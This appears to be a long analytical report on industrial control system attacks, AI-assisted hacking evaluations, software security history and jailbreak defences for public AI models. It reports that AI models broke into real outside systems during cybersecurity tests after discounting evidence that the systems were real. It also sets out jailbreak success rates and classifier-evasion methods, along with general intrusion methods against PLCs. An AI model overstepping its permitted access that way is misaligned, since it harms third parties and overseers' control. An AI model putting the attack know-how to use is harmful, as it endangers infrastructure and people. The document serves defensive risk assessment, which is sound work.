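Stuxnet is the only one of these attacks that had to cross something like a real air gap. Its makers infected companies outside Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and somebody eventually carried the malware in. Stuxnet targeted Windows computers used to program Siemens PLCs and replaced the software library that exchanged data with the controllers. This let it insert its own instructions and hide them from engineers. It stayed idle unless it found a particular arrangement of motor drives running at the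 speeds used for enrichment. When it found one, it ran the centrifuges far too fast, slowed them almost to a halt, and brought them back to normal speed.

An earlier version attacked the valves instead. The security consultant Ralph Langner found that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control room staff were vetted and their screens worked, but they were looking at old data. A planner that takes its measurements from a compromised controller would have the same problem.

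The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia got in through office networks. In 2015, employees of three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened infected attachments, and the intruders spent months collecting passwords, including those for a remote connection that required no other proof of identity. On 23 December they logged in as operators and used the control software's normal functions to open the breakers at about 30 substations. They then corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls. Crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

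A year later, malware called Industroyer sent the commands automatically, this time at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos later argued that the blackout was meant to be only the first stage of the attack. The attackers also tried to disable the relays that disconnect a line before a fault damages it, so that engineers might damage equipment when they restored power, but a programming error made this attempt fail.

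The Triton attackers targeted and reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, Schneider Electric devices whose only task was to shut the process down if it became dangerous. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers' code caused a fault, which led the controllers to shut the plant down as a precaution, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

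Later attackers often needed far less skill, because the equipment was already on the internet. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard began taking over Unitronics controllers whose owners had kept the factory password, 1111. The group got into at least 75 devices, including the controller of a pressure-boosting station at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. It had no grievance against Aliquippa and chose the controllers because an Israeli company made them. A utility considering who might want to attack its planner should therefore also consider who might want to attack the planner's supplier.

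The attack on energy sites in Poland disabled remote control but did not interrupt the power supply. According to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, every renewable site the intruders hit had an internet-facing remote-access device that accepted logins without a second authentication factor. The intruders damaged the software of the controllers that linked the sites to the grid operator. They also tried to wipe computers at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million people, but security software stopped them. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that Dragos attributes the attack on the energy sites to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it also blames for the 2016 Kyiv blackout. CERT Polska pointed to a different Russian group.

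The 2026 attacks on American industrial controllers did not require a software flaw. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, which US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran, that has been targeting controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. The group rents servers, installs the manufacturers' legitimate configuration software and connects to exposed controllers, which accept the connection. It has copied project files and altered the values on operators' displays.

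By August, suspected Iranian hackers had targeted water systems in several states. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Sabin (2026) reports changes in water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water. She also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, with no effect on the wider supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached are still unclear.

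### Why so little broke

Few of these attacks did lasting physical damage, and those that took the least effort were mostly a nuisance. This is evidence against treating every exposed controller as a likely disaster. If tens of thousands of controllers have been reachable for years, something other than isolation must have been protecting the public.

The security company Kaspersky thinks that what protected industrial control systems was mostly attackers' ignorance of the machinery. Help Net Security, drawing on Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026, describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the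 intruder also had to know which valve positions would push liquid into a compressor and that the liquid would destroy it.

The makers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, seem to have lacked that kind of knowledge. Its code for spreading through USB sticks worked, but the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a configuration file. A mistake in the check for the right target also made the program delete itself before that function could run.

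An older Australian case fits the same explanation. In 2000, after the council in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, had turned him down for a job, Vitek Boden sent radio commands to pumping stations and released about 800,000 litres of sewage into parks and waterways. He had worked for the company that installed the control system, so he already had knowledge that outsiders would have needed years to acquire. A former contractor or control-room engineer at the utility would be in much the same position.

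Equipment and people outside the attackers' control also limited the damage. The Saudi safety controllers shut the plant down when they failed, and the Ukrainian crews could still close breakers by hand. Neither safeguard depended on detecting the intruder early. This is the most encouraging part of the record for a planner, because an organisation can keep such safeguards whatever it decides about AI.

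One reason not to rely too heavily on the low number of destructive attacks is that an attacker may be able to do damage and choose not to. Process Online reports that a group Dragos calls KAMACITE spent 2025 systematically mapping control loops across US infrastructure, apparently without breaking anything. A state that wants to be able to cause a blackout during a crisis has good reason not to cause one earlier.

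Some attacks also go unnoticed for many years. Core parts of fast16, a sabotage program that the research group SentinelLabs uncovered only recently, date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and made the results of engineering simulations slightly wrong, without any warning to the engineers. One of its mechanisms activated only when a simulation of an explosion or compression passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium or plutonium reaches when a nuclear weapon compresses it. Because fast16 did not touch any machinery, no count of broken equipment would have included it. The same method would work well against a planner, which relies on power-flow software to check whether a schedule is safe.

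Attackers also target the safety equipment itself. Triton was one such attack, and the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA names Siemens safety controllers among the models that attackers were pursuing in 2026. An interlock that shares a network and a manufacturer with the main controller offers much less protection than its label suggests.

### Whether expertise is still scarce

To sabotage an industrial process, an outsider has to find a controller, get it to accept commands, identify what it controls and work out which commands would do harm. AI has helped much more with some of these steps than with others.

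Writing the commands is now close to trivial. The August advisory describes attackers who use scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers, then use AI to write scripts around snap7, a free software library that can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies judge that using AI this way dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed, and they think the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing, using what they read to plan later disruption.

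An attacker who had broken into several Mexican government bodies, looking for data to steal, also used Claude at the water utility in Monterrey. According to Dragos's investigation, as Help Net Security recounts it, Claude identified an industrial gateway on the utility's network as a valuable asset, so obscurity no longer protected the utility. When the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, it tried common passwords against many accounts. This failed because the utility had taken the ordinary precaution of using good passwords. Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

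Planning a whole attack is harder. Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan from information about a target and an objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

| Models in the Frenos tests | Complete plans that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The best three | About 90% |
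| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Strongest US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or find out why three frontier models did worse than a free one. Refusals or differences in training could be part of the reason. The models only wrote plans, and a plan that looks right may fail if the plant has a valve it did not account for. Frenos also benefits when utilities worry. On the other hand, its setup for guiding the models was simple, and co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one might have raised the scores.

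Two tests on real equipment gave somewhat different results. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a test in an isolated laboratory by Booz Allen, a US government contractor that also sells security services. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

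Researchers at Forescout, another security company, had a harder time when they used Claude to adapt a working attack from one model of WAGO controller to another. The job took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, and it left the controller unusable. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause an outage. A consultant quoted in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) says that researching an obscure system costs three dollars and takes three minutes. Forescout's experience suggests that a working attack takes more time and money, though hundreds of dollars is still very little compared with the cost of a specialist.

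AISI's tests are the best evidence of how fast the office network is becoming a weaker barrier. The institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them without human help.

| Range | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | A later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
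| The Last Ones | Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | The later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones requires 32 steps in sequence, and AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the later version's results, including the first success against Cooling Tower. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, US and British evaluators gave Kimi K3 its initial access to the network. Kimi K3's one success in ten is a poor score, but its weights are open, so users can run it on their own machines, where no provider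 can ban them.

Zero Energy was a different kind of test because its designers had not planted a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes the institute had not intended. The run counts in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would get that result less than one time in twenty. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

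The test conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. The test therefore measured only how often an attempt succeeds when nobody can detect it, so a utility with alert staff can't use it to predict how a campaign would end. GPT-6 Astra also can't break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

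Detection can still make a great difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on a water facility and a government organisation. CISA's team got an initial foothold in both. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation did not act on the alerts it received. SANS, a security training organisation, draws a similar lesson from Dragos's case records, where the same intrusions were slower and easier to detect on well-structured networks. Most of these attackers were human. An AI agent can work as slowly as necessary to avoid raising an alarm, and nobody has yet published a good test of how often utilities would catch one.

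Scarce expertise should therefore protect a utility much less than it did even a year ago. It still offers some protection at the last step, where an attacker must know what will break a particular process, though the Frenos and Booz Allen results suggest that this too is weakening. It offers little at the earlier steps, which used to discourage most people from trying, so the assumption of one serious campaign a year could go out of date faster than anything else in the calculation. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

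### AI test environments that were online

In 2026, AI companies also mistook connected systems for isolated ones. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions had described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

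A separate incident at AISI had a different cause. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying it had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests. The institute had not expected the models to use that access as they did.

The people running these tests knew far more about computer security than a typical waterworks does, and they had recently built the environments themselves for a known purpose. If they could be wrong about a connection, a utility with thirty years of equipment and a dozen suppliers should not trust its own network diagram. Industrial owners have mostly worried about outsiders getting in, but these models were already inside and connected to systems outside. A utility should therefore check both whether the planner's machine can reach an outside address and whether the planner can be reached from outside, and repeat both checks whenever a supplier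 has worked on the system.

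## What constant attack did for consumer platforms

Industrial controllers kept their weaknesses for decades, partly because few people tried to exploit them. Windows ran on hundreds of millions of computers, came under attack every day, and is now much harder to break into than it was in 2001. This only partly supports the idea that attacks make a system stronger, because attackers had been exploiting Windows for years before Microsoft changed how it built and repaired the software. The Windows record is therefore not enough to conclude that a public API will grow safer simply by being popular, or that the utility's planner will stay weak because it is private.

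### How Microsoft responded to the worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines running Microsoft's web server software in under 14 hours. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but administrators had to hear about it and install it themselves. Nimda followed in September, spreading by email, through shared folders and through openings that an earlier worm had left. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to consider other web servers, so Microsoft risked losing customers because of the attacks.

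Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", an email worm from 2000, led to Bill Gates's Trustworthy Computing memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining security flaws to Gates, then giving him a book on writing secure code. On 15 January 2002, Gates told all staff to put security ahead of new features when they conflicted. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. The Register mocked the memo when it printed it, noting that Microsoft had taken years of public humiliation to stop Outlook from launching malicious attachments automatically.

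The sneer seemed justified over the next two years. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 database servers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months before. In August, the Blaster worm reached home computers less than four weeks after the relevant patch came out. Microsoft later estimated that Blaster had infected at least eight million machines.

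Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The company's main problem was getting the fixes onto customers' machines. In October 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned the firewall on by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. The firewall would have stopped Blaster's messages from reaching the vulnerable service from the internet, even on an unpatched machine. Microsoft also made security reviews a compulsory part of writing software through the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* calls the most visible response to the memo.

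Microsoft used crash reports to decide what to fix first. With the user's permission, Windows XP sent the company a report when a program failed, and in 2002 chief executive Steve Ballmer told customers that about 1% of bugs caused half of all errors. The reports could also reveal attacks. In 2008, a Microsoft engineer noticed a cluster of crashes caused by failed attempts to exploit an unknown flaw in a networking service, and the company issued an emergency patch. In the campaign formula, d is the probability of this kind of detection, in which a failed attempt leaves a trace that reaches somebody who can close the route. The Conficker worm still infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

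### What it costs to break into a phone

Smartphone makers adopted many of these lessons early. Apple in particular decided which programs could run on an iPhone and sent updates directly to iPhone owners. The prices brokers offer for exploits, code that uses one or more flaws to take over a device, are a rough measure of the result. The table gives the highest prices three brokers have advertised.

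| Year | Broker | iPhone | Android |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million for a text-message attack on any smartphone | The same offer |

These are advertised prices, and outsiders rarely learn what a broker paid. Prices would also rise if more governments bought spyware, even if phones were no harder to attack. Prices can fall too. In 2020, Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had too many. Still, demand alone can't easily explain a rise of at least tenfold in nine years.

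Vendors now pay outsiders as well, through bug bounties. Microsoft began in 2013 with awards of up to $100,000. Apple's top award rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025, with bonuses that can take it above $5 million. Malicious buyers almost always pay more than the vendor, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). Bounties therefore work best on people who would prefer to report a flaw but need a reason to spend months looking for one.

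The best evidence of improvement is the decline in Android's memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. By Google's count, they made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The yearly number fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. Google left most of the old code alone and wrote more of the new code in languages such as Rust, which rule out most such mistakes. Because memory-safety flaws are concentrated in recent code, introducing fewer new ones reduced the total quickly.

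Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a hardware change in the iPhone 17 that protects memory. Each block of memory has a secret tag, which the chip checks on every access. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so when a program runs past the end of its block, the tags don't match and the system can shut the program down. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which stops attacks through stale references. Apple's in-house attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real exploit chains, in which several exploits run one after another, but could not restore any of them, even by swapping in new flaws.

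Outsiders found a way past the protection on a Mac in less than a year. In spring 2026 the security research team Calif used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to help build a working exploit for Apple's M5 chip, in five days according to TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming*. Calif's explanation, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) on Michael Tsai's blog, is that the attack starts from an ordinary user account on the machine and ends with full control, so an attacker would first need some other way in. Still, the exploit suggests that AI may bring exploit prices down again.

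### Whom the testing helps

Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gives a theory of how testing improves software. Give each flaw a rate ε, the chance that one random test triggers it. After t tests, the flaw is still undiscovered with probability e^(−εt), so the easy flaws go early and the hard ones remain. In a large program, Anderson finds, the density of flaws with rate ε is about k/ε, where k depends on how good the code was to begin with. Each tenfold step in difficulty then contains about the same number of flaws. Adding up the rates of all the flaws that remain gives the chance that the next test fails:

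∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Ten times as much total testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth. The rate never reaches zero, and each further tenfold reduction requires nine times as much new testing as has already been done.

On this model, popularity is a large advantage. A public API that handles a billion requests a day gets as many trials in one day as a planner that draws up 300 schedules a day would get in about 9,000 years. However, Anderson's proof assumes that somebody removes each flaw as soon as a test triggers it, and that nobody introduces new ones. A crash does not count towards t if the user just restarts the program.

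The data fit the model only loosely. Ozment found that people discovered flaws in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, more slowly over time. But Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no clear improvement in software quality from hunting flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) adds that the first security flaw in a new release often takes longer to appear than the next ones, because attackers need time to learn the code. Finding no flaws in the first few months is therefore poor evidence that a product is secure.

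Anderson's more surprising result is that making flaws harder to find does not, by itself, favour either side. Suppose a vendor hides its source code and every flaw becomes ten times harder to find. In 10,000 hours, its testers achieve only what they would have achieved in 1,000 with the code open, so they leave ten times the failure rate behind. But attackers also work at a tenth of the speed, so the two effects cancel. Opening the code would likewise help both sides equally.

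Attackers or defenders can gain an advantage when the two sides work under different conditions. Delays in fixing flaws favour attackers. Anderson cites a report that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them, and describes a vendor that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers also gain when a system has many rare flaws. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of testing, together they cause a failure about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular flaw first.

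The rate at which separate people find the same flaw shows how close real software comes to this extreme. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which the vendor has not released a fix. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws reported to four software projects.

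| Study | What it counted | Share found by more than one party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, one year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, all 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–2016 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
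| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 3.5% |

Some of the gap comes from counting over different periods and some from who was searching. People who report flaws to vendors often use automated testing, which tends to find different flaws from the manual analysis that exploit developers also use. The records are also imperfect. Herr and colleagues lowered their first figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after rechecking the data. Many of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's own testing tools or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. The two OpenSSL duplicates do not include Heartbleed, which two parties found within days of each other.

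Even the higher figures mean that fixing one flaw seldom disarms a particular attacker. At Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate, an attacker with ten unpatched flaws would lose about one every two years through other people's discoveries. Exploits in their data lasted 6.9 years on average. Google's and Apple's approach therefore looks better than finding flaws one at a time, since a change that blocks a whole class of flaws can disable exploits the vendor has never seen. Both studies predate AI bug-hunting, and separate parties may find the same flaws more often if they all search with the same few models.

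### Exposure without repair

Home routers help test whether exposure to attack is enough to improve security, because they sit on the open internet and attackers probe them constantly. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and similar devices, largely by trying a short list of factory passwords. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated how long flaws in different products stayed usable in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. They counted from the last major release before a flaw's discovery to the day the vendor published a fix. Attackers had exploited most of the flaws they studied.

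| Product | Flaws studied | Median days until a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home routers and connected devices | 8 | 1,169 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 |
| Phones | 20 | 91 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 |

The nearly thirteenfold gap between routers and phones is probably too large to be an accident, even though some of the samples are tiny and the starting date is only a guess at when each flaw appeared. The gap also leaves out the time owners take to install a fix, and some routers never get one.

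Router makers lacked most of what had helped Microsoft. A cheap router sends no crash reports, and its maker often can't install an update without the owner's help. The maker also loses little when a router is compromised, because the owner may never notice that it is attacking somebody else. Anderson and Moore argue in *Information Security Economics* that incentives are becoming as important to dependability as technical design. In *Security Mindset*, a professional tester writes that, over two decades, the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how much its leaders rewarded fixing them. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without repairing it.

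Phones that do not receive available updates stay open to attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running software from 2019 to 2023. The kit did not work on the current version of the iPhone's software. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. One of the flaws involved had been public since Apple fixed it in January 2024. Suspected Russian spies used the same kit on Ukrainian websites in summer 2025, and by the end of that year criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek reports that the security company iVerify called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

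### A rich attacker with one target

By 2021, years of constant attack had removed the iPhone flaws that ordinary criminals could find and afford to use, but a customer willing to pay millions for a single target could still buy one that remained. That year, researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that customers of the spyware company NSO Group could take over up-to-date iPhones with a message that the victim did not have to open. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. In their data, the median time to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit was 22 days.

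Such tools spread beyond their first users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces a second iPhone kit, which exploits six flaws, through several spyware vendors and suspected state groups with targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) reports that a version leaked online a week after researchers identified the kit. Apple had patched all six flaws by then, so the leak mainly endangered people who had not updated.

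Expensive exploits therefore protect a phone's ordinary owner much better than a dissident or a minister. The utility is more like the minister, since anyone who wants to cause a blackout in its city has to attack that utility. If its planner runs on a popular commercial model, the utility benefits from everyone else's attacks on that model, but that may not be enough to protect it against a state.

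### Patching code and retraining a model

A public API provider already has some of the advantages that Microsoft had to build. It can replace the model for everyone at once, and it receives every request, whereas Microsoft saw only crashes. But it may find attacks harder to recognise. A failed exploit often crashes a program, but a failed jailbreak produces a refusal much like thousands of others that day, and a successful one produces a fluent answer. A person or another model has to read and judge the exchange.

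The larger difference is in the repair. Suppose a program accepts messages longer than the space set aside for them. An engineer can add a length check that rejects every over-long message, whatever it contains, and then rerun the old exploit to confirm that it fails. The repaired code will behave the same way on every phone that installs it.

Software repairs can also be too narrow. In 2015, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of Android flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for the original flaw left many related ones open, several of which other people later found. *Security Mindset* describes an organisation whose website let attackers insert their own code into its pages. A tester reported the same flaw every year, and each time the organisation added a filter for the attack text in the latest report.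 It could have fixed the flaw completely at any point by encoding the text so that a browser would display it and never run it.

Nobody has found an equivalent of that encoding for jailbreaks. When a developer trains a model against one jailbreak, the training adjusts a very large number of weights to make the model less likely to comply with that prompt and others like it. No single line of code contained the mistake, so the developer can't tell exactly which other prompts the repair covers. If the training blocks nine out of ten rewordings, an attacker who picks rewordings at random will need ten attempts on average to get through. AI4I's attacking model, which learned from each refusal, usually needed only one or two rewrites.

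Unlike a narrow patch, retraining can block attacks that nobody has reported. This may explain part of the 40-fold rise in jailbreaking effort that AISI measured between two models, though better filters around the model could also explain it.

Uncertainty about what retraining changes undermines both assumptions behind k/t. Training against a reported jailbreak may only partly remove it, and later training for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals that used to work. Developers also replace their models far more often than Microsoft replaced Windows, so they cannot assume old test results still apply. A provider has to rerun its collection of known jailbreaks against every new version, and even a perfect score covers only the wordings in the collection.

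## Choosing defences for a public API

Retraining can't rule out the next jailbreak, so providers of public models add other defences. A customer first has to get an account. The model may then refuse a request, and separate classifiers, smaller models that score text for danger, check inputs and outputs. Afterwards the provider can look for patterns across the account's activity and ban the customer. Each defence uses computing power, reduces customers' privacy or loses their goodwill, and the evidence is much better for some defences than for others.

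### Deciding who gets which model

Requiring an email address and a payment card keeps out almost nobody. Effective vetting requires more, such as proof of an employer and a reason for wanting the model, and most of a public API's customers would not accept that. Such vetting therefore makes most sense for the few abilities that could do the most damage.

Anthropic now offers one underlying model with both public and restricted access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). This split began with an earlier version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and had given it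 to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Anthropic kept the split in its next release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as still restricted to vetted partners.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that in June, the safeguards on the public version, Fable 5, could block requests that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. If the filter flags a student's harmless biology question, the student still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Because false alarms do less harm this way, Anthropic can use a more sensitive filter than it could if it refused every flagged request.

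Vetting is less effective against states, which can pose as customers. Someone who stole a vetted partner's login would also get access to a model with some of its safeguards lifted.

Customers also risk losing access to a model, as happened when Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time before restoring them. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response and that Anthropic classed as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most of the harmful requests in a field. The distinction matters because somebody building a weapon needs answers to many questions, and a narrow jailbreak may get them only one.

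### Teaching the model to refuse

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, though it also makes the model decline some harmless requests.

The newest figures come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the AI4I study whose attacking model learned from each refusal. It compares three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using attacks that adapt to the model's replies and attacks that get a single try. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

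| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attacks that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success when the model answered, adaptive attacks | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success when the model answered, single-try attacks | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Success on cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

The newest model did worst overall. Against adaptive attacks, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it answered less often. When they did answer, the two were about equally easy to break. Fable 5.1's weakness to single-try attacks looks more like a real step backwards, though Franco used a different attacking model for it and trusts the direction of the change more than its size. The tests left out the filters and monitoring around a finished product, which would lower all the attack success rates.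 Even so, customers should not assume that an upgrade is at least as hard to jailbreak as the version it replaces.

Refusal training can also look perfect when a buyer tests only direct requests, yet give almost no protection against simple attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field tested. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The attacks took an attacker roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

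### Screening requests and answers

FAR.AI's July leaderboard shows that providers differ widely in security. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques and had an experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
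| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Finding none in 1,000 random attacks means the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, so the last two costs are only lower bounds. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which did best in Franco's study. Fable 5 gave 620 confirmed harmful answers in that study. The two results are compatible because Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request, while a universal jailbreak has to work across many requests.

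To close the gap, Timm and colleagues recommend screening the request, the model's reasoning and its answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic does this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past it by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. The newer system judges each part of the answer together with the request that led to it.

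Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive, so Anthropic screens in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a danger score from numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run. If the score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

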